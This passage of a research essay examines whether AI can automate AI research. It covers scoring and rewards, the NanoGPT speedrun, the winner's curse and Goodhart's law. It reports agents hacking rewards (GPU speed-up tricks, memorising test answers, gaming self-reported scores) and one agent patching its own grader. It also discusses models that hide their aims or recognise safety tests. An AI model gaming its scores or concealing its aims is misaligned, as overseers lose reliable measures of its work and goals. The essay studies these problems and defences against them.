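Whole projects can also be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which compares the gain from a training method invented by agents with the gain from a recent human method that isn't in the models' training data. The human result is a demanding standard, but each one works only until new models are trained on text about it. People also pick the problem, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent would have chosen a good one.

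### The NanoGPT speedrun

The case for the second premise relies most heavily on training loss. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that grew out of Karpathy's code for training small language models. Entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. They may change the model's design, settings and training method, but not the text. The loss is measured in natural logarithms per token (a word or part of a word), so a model at 3.28 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among e^3.28, or about 27, equally likely ones. Entrants cut the record from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to about 3 minutes in early 2025.

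Greenblatt argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026) that companies can package many AI research tasks for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and presumably do so already. Each task is a sealed computing environment that contains a training program, some data and a grader. The model might have to train an image classifier or a video generator, or implement a particular idea for a new algorithm.

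Suppose the starting program takes 180 seconds, and four attempts at improving it take 162, 171, 180 and 189 seconds. If the score is the number of seconds saved, the attempts get 18, 9, 0 and −9. The average is 4.5 and the standard deviation about 10.1, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the best attempt, even though that attempt saved only 18 seconds. If the attempts had instead been scored pass or fail on halving the time, all four would have failed, and the model would have learned nothing.

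Greenblatt thinks machine learning suits AI training better than mathematics does in some respects, because partial progress is easier to measure. Someone trying to double the speed of training can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Greenblatt adds that improvements in machine learning can usually be combined without interfering with one another. If each change cuts the time by 10%, 26 of them reduce 45 minutes to about 3 (45 × 0.9²⁶ ≈ 2.9). The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found fit this pattern on a smaller scale, averaging about half a percent each.

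The cost of checking is manageable too. A check that takes three minutes on eight GPUs uses 0.4 GPU-hours, which costs $1 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Checking sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 such tasks would cost $160,000, though an agent that ran 20 trial experiments before submitting each answer would multiply that by about 20. By contrast, a single run on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days would cost $36 million. Sixteen attempts at one task of that size would cost $576 million, so nobody can train a model by reinforcement learning on such tasks.

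The speedrun therefore provides a reward for one part of AI research. The training text is fixed, so entrants can't improve their score with better data, and some of the winning tricks may depend on the size of the model or the type of GPU. Greenblatt's fuller plan adds small training runs on large models and a few experiments near full scale.

### Recipes and theories

AI has been best at settling well-defined questions in mathematics, and Patel argues that this skill will matter even more in machine learning. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and they care about many obscure conjectures mainly because work on them may lead to new theories. AI laboratories want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter. Patel thinks progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has required little new theory over the past 15 years. A system that tried thousands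 of ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be very valuable to a laboratory even if it never produced a theory.

Patel was partly answering Ord, who disputes that automating proof would leave nothing more to do in mathematics. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord observes that there are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but went through them in no useful order, would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Someone has to pick the question, and that can be most of the work. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question "is this true?" already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. Ord finds very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask good questions, because the skill has no good benchmark and therefore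 no good training data or verifiable reward.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This shows how much a system can achieve by answering other people's questions, but it doesn't refute Ord's point, because people had chosen the problem.

Patel's better reply is that machine learning needs fewer new questions. Once a laboratory has chosen a metric, the question is nearly always whether a given change improves it. Karpathy's agent could make progress even though only about one in 35 of its experiments helped, because the loss showed which ones did. A mathematician who proves hundreds of random theorems has no comparable number for picking out the few that matter. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

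So Ord's objection does little to weaken the claim that AI can improve a given metric, but it does apply to the choice of metric and to ideas that don't improve any existing metric.

### Who defines the metric

Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is defining metrics that systems can't game. Much of this work, Wu adds, is done through the choice of data and training environments, and mistakes take a lot of work to fix later. Wu therefore thinks Patel's suggestion that AI will automate the data leaves out the hard part, which is defining the metrics.

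Greenblatt's account of how training environments improved gives Wu some support. Patel thought human experts had been essential, and cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds such environments. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data. He said the environments had improved mainly because developers better understood which ones to build and how to structure them, and that AI systems then did much of the building. If Greenblatt is right, experts' labour isn't the bottleneck. Knowing which environments to build matters more, and that is close to what Wu means by defining the metric.

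Patel's main reply to Wu is that good learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also works well for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models became useful in many other fields. So a laboratory doesn't need a perfect definition of intelligence, because a real advance will raise scores on many imperfect measures at once.

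This gives researchers a defence against gaming. A trick that exploits one benchmark is unlikely to also lower the loss on unseen text and help a model learn new games faster. But both of Patel's examples are successes. Other methods must have improved translation and then proved useless elsewhere, and nobody can tell how often a gain on one measure signals a general advance without counting those failures too.

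The video game proxy shows how much is still left to define. In the August interview, Patel described a task in which an AI system trains a game-playing model that gets better each time it plays the same game. Improvement would count whether it came from a new kind of memory or from better use of a long context (the text a model can take in at once), so the score would be open to unexpected ideas. But each game is new to the system only once, so training would need a steady supply of new games, and someone would have to check that they reward learning and have no shortcut like the overpowered card in EBR-bench.

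Tom Reed goes further than Wu, claiming that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. Patel raised a similar worry with Greenblatt, saying that people had to use OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to discover that it wasn't very good. A system designing its own successor would need to know whether the successor could run a business or negotiate a trade deal, and no sealed environment contains those tasks.

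Greenblatt answered that developers could keep some environments out of training and use them to test how far skills carry over, including on strange real-world tasks that last several days. Greenblatt also thinks that AI systems that were extremely good only at research, chip design and robotics would be enough to transform the world. This second point is stronger here, because the argument's conclusion is about AI research, not trade deals. But it doesn't remove the problem, since a company still has to decide which abilities its next model should have.

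### Would a score have led to scaling laws?

Two past discoveries provide a test of how far scores can lead. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. A simple version is

L = E + aC^(−b)

where C is the compute used in training, E is the loss that remains however large C becomes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Such laws help companies decide how to divide their compute between a larger model and more text. Patel raised them in the August interview as an example of an idea that improved later models, but only after a long and expensive investigation.

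One method of finding the best division works like this:

1. Choose a compute budget and train models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run costs the same.
2. Note which size has the lowest loss.
3. Repeat with larger budgets.
4. Plot the best size against the budget and extend the line to the run that the company wants to do.

The speedrun's score would not have led a system to do this. An agent with eight GPUs can find the best model size for its own budget by trial and error, and it gains nothing from knowing how the best size changes at budgets it will never have. A score for predicting the loss of a run a hundred times larger would have done better. Such a score is strict, and calculating it takes little compute if the large run has already taken place. The researchers that Owen interviewed proposed a similar test, in which a system gets existing experimental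 data and must work out the scaling law. But the test was easy to propose in 2024 because everyone knew by then that scaling laws existed and were useful, whereas no score had measured whether a researcher could recognise that the prediction was worth making.

Even with the right score, researchers can arrive at a wrong scaling law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.73, where C is training compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind put the exponent near 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 29 times as large under the OpenAI law but only 10 times as large under the DeepMind law. Each law fitted its own team's experiments. DeepMind then used its law to train a model that beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, with about the same compute.

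Greenblatt is unimpressed by the example of scaling laws because they are quick to explain, and sees machine learning as a shallow field with few ideas that take long to understand. Ord's history of geometry suggests that ideas that are quick to explain can still be hard to discover. Ord writes that the ideas behind curved space, fractals and higher dimensions could all have been explained to Euclid in an afternoon, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. However, researchers found scaling laws within a decade of the start of the deep learning boom, which fits Greenblatt's view better than Ord's.

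### Would a score have led to the transformer?

The transformer seems a better case for scores, since its inventors were trying to beat the best results in translation. They invented it in 2017, but Patel reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have done so two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text, as a way to carry information across long sequences and do more training in parallel.

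Attention first improved translation as an addition to older networks that read a sentence one word at a time. A system that made one change at a time and kept whatever raised the score could well have found that step. The transformer removed the word-by-word reading. That change alone would probably have made translation worse, because the model also needed other adjustments to train well and a new way to represent word order. The system would then have rejected the change.

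A system with a large budget could try combinations. Suppose there were 50 plausible changes, and the breakthrough required a particular four of them. There are 230,300 ways to choose four from 50, and a laboratory could afford to test them all at $1 each. If the breakthrough required six changes, there would be nearly 16 million combinations. Researchers with good intuition don't try every combination, and a system with some intuition wouldn't either. But the example shows why repeated testing against a score can be enough to find some inventions and hopeless for others that look only slightly more complicated.

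If Douglas is right, the score and most of the ingredients were available for two years without anyone finding the combination. Supporters of the second premise can say that AI systems will search much faster than people did. Sceptics can reply that the choice of ingredients looks obvious only because everyone now knows the answer.

Greenblatt gives another example of a late discovery. Developers could probably have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3 to reason through mathematics problems, with interesting results, years before they made the method work. They could already score the model using the answers to the problems, but Greenblatt thinks they lacked the right settings, bug-free code and a feel for the details. When a new idea gets a low score, the score doesn't show whether the idea or the implementation is at fault. This limits what scores can do, but better programming would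 reduce the problem, and programming is among the easiest skills to train.

### The largest runs

When Patel asked which part of AI research was least verifiable, Greenblatt named decisions about large experiments, because "you only get a few tries". A company has to decide what goes into its biggest training run and can't afford to repeat the run to test the other choice.

With few tries, it is hard even to tell good judgement from luck. Suppose an AI system makes the right call 60% of the time, where a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 150 independent decisions. At three such decisions a year, that would take about 50 years.

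Small runs can also give misleading results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements have small or negative effects at small scale and become more valuable as compute grows. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, that factor is (4/1.1)^(1/5), or about 1.29. At 10¹⁸ operations, roughly the scale of the speedrun, training would then be only 1.1/1.29², or about 0.66, times as efficient with the design as without it, so an agent guided only by the speedrun would reject the design.

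One remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, as researchers do with scaling laws for loss. Greenblatt suggests others. A company can accept a somewhat weaker model so that it can do smaller runs and repeat them more often, and Greenblatt thinks companies have already moved in this direction. It can plant subtle bugs in training programs and reward a model for finding them, which matters because bugs reportedly ruined several large runs. It can also wait to see which of an AI system's real experiments worked and turn those into new training tasks.

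These remedies only partly solve the problem. Greenblatt expects AI systems to struggle most with choosing which large experiments will reduce the risk of a big run and with picking settings when the evidence is unclear, but also expects skills learned on smaller tasks to carry over well enough.

The limit matters most to people who expect AI research to speed up dramatically without more hardware. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated the chance of a feedback loop in which AI systems use a fixed pool of compute ever more efficiently. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Each large experiment would use compute that could run thousands of small ones, so the loop would depend heavily on scores from small runs predicting the results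 of large ones.

The share of hours that AI could take over is a poor guide to how much of research must have a score for the second premise to hold. Some of Owen's interviewees described their work in ways that suggested AI could take over more than half their hours if it could pass tests of implementation and debugging, but the same researchers said that high-level planning took relatively little time and was crucial to a project's productivity. In the strict sense of "score", the premise holds for most of the engineering and a good deal of the search for better recipes. For choosing problems and making decisions on the largest runs, it holds only in the loose sense or after a long wait, so the argument has to rely on skill carrying over from the scored tasks.

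### Alignment research

Some parts of alignment research can be scored. Researchers can build tasks that allow cheating and count how often a model cheats. They can also train a model to have a hidden aim and test whether the methods of a team that doesn't know the aim can uncover it. This score is strict because the researchers can check the team's answer against the aim they planted. But there is no trusted score for whether an ordinary model, with no planted aim, has the aims its developers intended.

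Testing a model's behaviour doesn't establish its aims. A model can behave well in a safety test because it has the intended aims, because it has other aims that happen to call for the same behaviour, or because it recognises the test. By contrast, a model can't get a low loss on truly unseen text without predicting the text well, whatever its aims.

Suppose half of all models have the intended aims, and 99% of those pass a test. If only 20% of the other models pass, a model that passes has an 83% chance of having the intended aims. If 95% of the others pass, the chance is 51%, so passing is almost no evidence of intended aims. To measure how often the other models pass, researchers would need a set of models known to have developed unintended aims by accident. But identifying those models requires the test that the researchers are trying to validate. Researchers can use models with planted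 aims instead, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

A mistake in capability research usually shows up later, when the model performs badly. But a mistake about a model's aims may stay hidden until the model has a chance to act on them, and by then it may be too late to use the result as feedback.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, tells Patel (2026) in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* that he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Combining approaches could improve the odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be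 a 78% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6³). The failures probably wouldn't be independent, since a test that missed one kind of bad aim could make all three approaches look successful.

Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution during a period of very rapid progress. Someone would then have to judge whether the proposed solution worked. Experts could assess the arguments for it, but that is the kind of loose score that *TASTE* uses, and the AI systems might understand the subject better than the experts. Some researchers hope to find precise mathematical definitions of concepts like goals and agency, which might let them check proposals much as engineers check the design of a bridge. No such definitions are generally accepted yet.

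The second premise can be true without any of this, because CSET uses "AI research" to mean work that improves what AI systems can do. A company could automate that work with the scores it already has and still have no reliable way to tell what the resulting systems were trying to achieve.

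## How scores steer automated research and how they mislead it

An automated research system needs a measure of quality for three purposes. Its developers need a *training reward* to make the underlying model better at research. The system needs a *selection score* to decide which experimental results to keep and build on. And a person or the system has to judge which question is worth pursuing. In a project to speed up the training of small language models, the reward might be how much training time each practice attempt saves, and the selection score might be a small model's loss after a fixed training time. Neither number measures whether training speed is worth working on.

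The same kind of grader can supply both the reward and the selection score, but laboratories buy different tasks for each. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* explains that laboratories buy many cheap tasks for training because they use each one only a few times. They pay more for eval tasks because they run each eval on hundreds of model versions that they never release.

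### Rewarding a model for research

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. A model proposed ideas for improving the training of a small language model, and an automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was 1 divided by the loss, or zero if the run failed. Each idea took eight GPUs, so 1,024 GPUs could test 128 ideas at once.

This reward can favor safe ideas over ambitious ones. A safe idea that leaves the loss at 3.28 earns 1/3.28, or 0.305. A bold one that would cut the loss to 3.00 earns 0.333 if it runs and nothing if it crashes, so it must run more than 91% of the time to have the higher expected reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on experimental results raised the average reward but not the best result, because models converged on simple ideas. Many promising ideas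 also failed because the agent assigned to implement them couldn't, which added noise to the reward.

A laboratory cares more about its best idea than its average one, but rewarding only the best result in each group can reward luck, because that result is the most likely to have benefited from it. Every system that keeps its highest scorers has the same problem.

### The research loop

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, shows how a selection score directs a search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works like this:

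1. The system picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the chosen program.
4. A grader runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program with its score and starts again.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, because a weaker approach may lead to a better one. Grading one program can take about 100 hours of computing, so the system can try each program on easy cases first and drop it if it does badly.

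AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up a program used to train Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, this was a small case of an AI system speeding up its own development. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design Google's next AI chips.

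People did much of the work in these projects. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user has to write a description of the problem, a starting program, and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made its mathematical discoveries, and advised on how to state them. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that the most time-consuming part of a project in algebraic geometry was revising the tests and penalties until the score matched the mathematical goal. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) adds that mathematicians still had to interpret what the system found and prove that it held in general.

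People also designed the search itself. *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that in systems like AlphaEvolve, the language model only proposes candidates inside a fixed loop. A more recent system, AIDE², lets an AI agent redesign the search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a model to reach a target, guided by a public score until it has used up its budget. It then submits one solution, which a grader scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

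In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of an agent and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. AIDE²'s first agent always built on its highest-scoring program. The final one divided its effort among five strategies and kept its prompts short, which left more of the budget for experiments. This final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

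People still chose the tasks, metrics and budgets and set the rule for keeping a rewrite, and Weco's own agent did the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues also tried having one of the discovered agents do the rewriting. Its three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with Weco's agent. Three runs each are too few to show which is better, so there is no evidence yet that an agent that improves at research tasks also gets better at improving agents.

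### How selection misleads

Suppose a system tests 100 changes to a training program and none of them affects performance. Each measured result includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such results is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change will look about 1.25 points better than the original (2.51 × 0.5). If the system tests that change again on fresh data, the expected gain is zero.

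Now suppose the changes do have real effects, which average zero and vary as much as the noise. The measured results then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, and the best one looks 1.77 points better. About half of that, 0.89 points, is real. In general, when the real effects average zero, the real share of the winner's apparent gain is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the real effects and e is that of the noise.

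Most changes to a good program make it worse, which further lowers the share of the measured gain that is real. If the real effects average −0.5 points and have the same spread as before, the top-scoring change appears to add 1.27 points but actually adds 0.39.

Many evals also have more noise than 0.5 points. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the noise is 0.5 points on a test of 10,000 questions and 5 points on a test of 100. On the smaller test, the best of 100 useless changes would look 12.5 points better.

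Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher. When the loops scored every rewrite on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Some of the improvement was real, since accuracy on new questions rose by 14 to 24 points on a task of sorting questions by type.

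The results were worse when a newer model started from instructions that were already good. On two tasks, scores from 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on new questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. A loop's own score may therefore become less trustworthy as easy improvements run out. The experiments used models of modest size and changed only their instructions, so the figures may not carry over to changes in training programs.

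The same effect could explain why the AIDE² agent accepted at step 85 had a higher grade than the one accepted at step 47 but did worse on two of the four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues expected some reversals because the grade averages over very different tasks. They also warn that one lucky rewrite, once accepted, can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction.

However, reusing a test many times doesn't always do much harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why scores on reused data and new data stay close in ordinary machine learning research, though the gap could in principle be large. The title suggests that a change described in only a few words can't contain many answers to particular questions. The gain from luck alone also grows slowly with the number of tries. The best of a million useless changes would appear to raise the score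 by about 2.4 points, compared with 1.25 for the best of a hundred. Reuse is most dangerous when the test is small or the system can see the questions.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Fresh data corrects for luck, but not for a score that rewards the wrong thing. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. At first, the easiest way to raise a score is often to do better work. Once those improvements run out, more of the remaining ways to raise it are tricks, or changes that sacrifice something the score leaves out. *Decision System Engineering* describes this pattern in systems that generate many answers and pick the one that scores highest on a stand-in for quality. As the number of answers grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, while its true quality peaks and then falls.

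Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, as with the sorting programs that only stored ten sorted lists. It happens even in low-level GPU code, which has one of the best scores in AI research. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small GPU programs and showed them how fast each program ran by itself. They then put the programs into the training of three real models to see how much of the speed-up survived. By their count, the starting agent had hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, the final AIDE² agent in 32% and Weco's own agent in 39%. The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging, because the system had not selected for it, but the final agent's lead over Weco's is only three cases.

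In a case from July 2026, coding agents were improving a program for recordings of Quran recitation. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the score couldn't distinguish a better algorithm from one that had memorised more of the test. After each run, the agents also got a report of their failures with the expected answers. For a second study, the experimenters removed those answers, set aside 107 examples for a final test, and told the agents that memorising the other 151 would not help.

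Misleading scores can also make a system discard its best work. In MLE-bench, a benchmark based on machine learning competitions, agents choose which of their solutions to submit. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing by the hidden test score, rather than by the score agents could see, raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the same data, and adds that bugs can also inflate scores. The figure probably overstates the loss somewhat, because choosing by the hidden score also favours solutions that were lucky on the hidden test.

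An agent can also go wrong without gaming its score, if it writes poor tests for its own work. Mechanize gave models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. The models could compare their program with a perfect reference at any time. Most tested their program only by letting a game start up, and none tested it by playing a game. The programs usually started games correctly but did badly once someone began to play.

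### Defences and their costs

Before research starts, developers can test the grader on the unmodified starting state, which should fail, and on a known solution, which should pass. Suppose the task is to fix a program that adds up invoices wrongly, and the grader checks only that the program runs without an error message. The broken program would pass, which exposes the fault in the grader. Testing a known solution can catch the opposite mistake, where the grader rejects correct work, for example because it requires a file name that the instructions never mention. If the grader gives a numerical score instead of a pass or fail, the starting program should get its usual score and the known improvement should get a higher one.

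These checks take only two runs, but an open problem has no known solution to try. They also don't rule out shortcuts, so developers should also test the scoring on incorrect solutions that a system might stumble on. In the algebraic geometry project, some apparently perfect scores came from weak tests or faults in the scoring.

On one of AIDE²'s tasks, the private scoring program had a fault that made it crash on every test case if a solution failed just one. Testing the program with a partly correct solution would have revealed this. The final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the fault when it might have exploited it. But the patch means that the agent's code could affect its own grading, and part of the rise in its grade may come from the repair. AlphaEvolve's users avoid such interference by keeping the scoring function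 out of the system's reach.

*Held-out tests* use data that played no part in the search. To speed up Gemini's training, Google's engineers collected the sizes of the tables that the program had to multiply in practice, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the rest for testing. This is easy when data is plentiful. But a held-out score becomes less independent each time it is used to decide what to keep. AIDE² used its private scores to choose among 99 rewrites, so Srikanth and colleagues needed four more benchmarks. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions used about a tenth of the budget and cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as a typical gain, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

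*Replication* means running the same experiment again. In the example where real effects vary as much as the noise, testing each of the 100 changes four times halves the noise and raises the winner's expected real gain from 0.89 points to 1.12. Spending the same budget on 400 different changes, each tested once, would raise it to 1.05. Replication is slightly better here, but trying more changes would be better if there were much less noise. Mechanize's staff say that telling two neighbouring versions of a model apart often takes dozens of runs of each task.

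Confirming every gain before accepting it can also make a system reject real improvements. Hu and Tang tried choosing the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. Loops using this rule ended 1.6 points lower, on average, than loops that kept whatever scored best, though the difference was within the margin of error. The rule probably rejected some real improvements because splitting a small test makes each half noisier.

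*Using several metrics* makes gaming harder, because a trick that raises one may lower another. Novikov and colleagues found that it often improved results even on the one metric they cared about, perhaps because different metrics favour different kinds of programs, which gives the model more varied ideas to build on. Someone still has to decide how much of one metric to give up for another, and metrics that share a flaw don't protect against it. For example, ten ways of timing a GPU program by itself would all miss what happens when it runs inside a real training program.

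*Confirmation at larger scale* comes closest to testing what people want. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. Engineers tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads that the system hadn't seen, then deployed it across all the data centres, where it has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Deployment was fairly safe because the rule only ranked computers that could already run the job. Testing a new design for a large model at full scale is much more expensive.

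*Human review* can catch what automatic tests miss. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that runs one of Google's models, and the automatic tests checked it only on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs. But experts' time is scarce, and what these systems produce can be hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of their final agent matter. For example, one of its rules, apparently meant to discount lucky scores, never changed a choice. Reviewers can't rely on the systems' own summaries, since the write-ups in Epoch AI's InnovationEval trial overstated the results. Outside reviewers also often lack the material to check the results. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or activity logs, which are needed to reproduce a run.

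### Choosing the question

All these defences assume that the research question has already been chosen. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that systems have improved themselves most where the checks on their work are strongest. It distinguishes checking results from the earlier problem of "choosing what deserves evaluation at all", which stronger checks don't solve.

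If AI systems can work only where there is a score, they may pursue what is measurable over what is important. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that systems like AlphaEvolve can cover only fields with an automatic grader, while complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear ones. Work can drift towards the measurable without anyone choosing it. *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's report on a model that operates a computer, notes that training data tends to fill up with short tasks in a single program because they are easy to set up, while long tasks that span several programs remain rare.

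Human researchers also favour problems that give quick results. Automation would strengthen this preference if measurable work took a hundredth of the resources it does now and other work took as much as before. A laboratory could then see daily progress on training speed but none on, for example, why its model gives worse advice in long conversations, and shift its computing power towards training speed. Wu's objection that defining the metrics is most of the work applies here.

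A system that chose its own questions would at least have to recognise a bad proposal. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They removed the results and asked twelve models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They based the reference answers on the conference reviewers' soundness scores, excluding papers with middling scores or much disagreement.

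The models were strongly biased towards approving. On average, they approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the weak ones. An approval therefore carries little information, because 58% of all the proposals were sound, compared with about 63% of the approved ones. If only one proposal in ten were sound, as might happen when a system generates thousands of ideas, 12% of the approved ones would be sound.

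Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The approval rate fell to 20% for weak proposals, but also to 36% for sound ones. That might suit a laboratory with plenty of ideas and few computers, since about 72% of the approved proposals would now be sound. But the instruction affected the models very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 became better balanced, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected everything.

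The conference's reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores might reflect things that a proposal can't show. To check, Ho and colleagues had twelve researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. The benchmark didn't measure how well people would do at the same task, and the models it tested are now several generations old. GPT-5.4 could also spot gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This is like testing a grader on a solution known to be bad, and GPT-5.4 passed while still missing subtler flaws.

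One reply is that people can train AI to judge proposals, because those judgements can also be scored, as SoundnessBench already does. Ho and colleagues started from more than 35,000 submissions, so reviewers' opinions could supply plenty of training examples. They expect that reliable judgement will require targeted training, calibration or human review. Such a judge needn't be very accurate to be useful. If the noise in its ratings were as large as the real differences between proposals, half of the apparent advantage of the top-rated proposal out of 100 would still be real.

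The reply is convincing about soundness, but a model trained on reviewers' scores learns what reviewers approve of. If the same system also writes the proposals, it will search for ones that score higher than they deserve. Training on the results of experiments would guard against this better, but that is practical only when experiments are cheap and quick, such as those that cost a dollar, and not when they take a year. A sound proposal can also be unimportant. A proposal to make a tiny model train 1% faster could get full marks from SoundnessBench, which measures only whether the experiment would test the hypothesis.

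## What trials of AI systems doing AI research have found

In the trials published in 2026, AI systems generally did better when the scoring was stricter, as we would expect if AI needs a usable score to take over a piece of research. But the loosely scored trials also tended to involve longer projects and require newer ideas, which could also explain the weaker results.

### Improving a known number

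The AI company Prime Intellect ran one of the most tightly scored trials, on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Its agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to bring a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28. The program they start with takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. The successful changes are to the optimizer, the part of the program that calculates how to adjust each parameter at each step. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Prime Intellect's work as a case of agents beating expert human performance. But the agents know from the start that a better method exists, so they never have to decide whether it is worth looking for one.

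*PostTrainBench*, in which agents improve small models, also has an automatic score. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the best result rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. Agents don't always use the time they have. According to a note on the leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

### Choosing experiments

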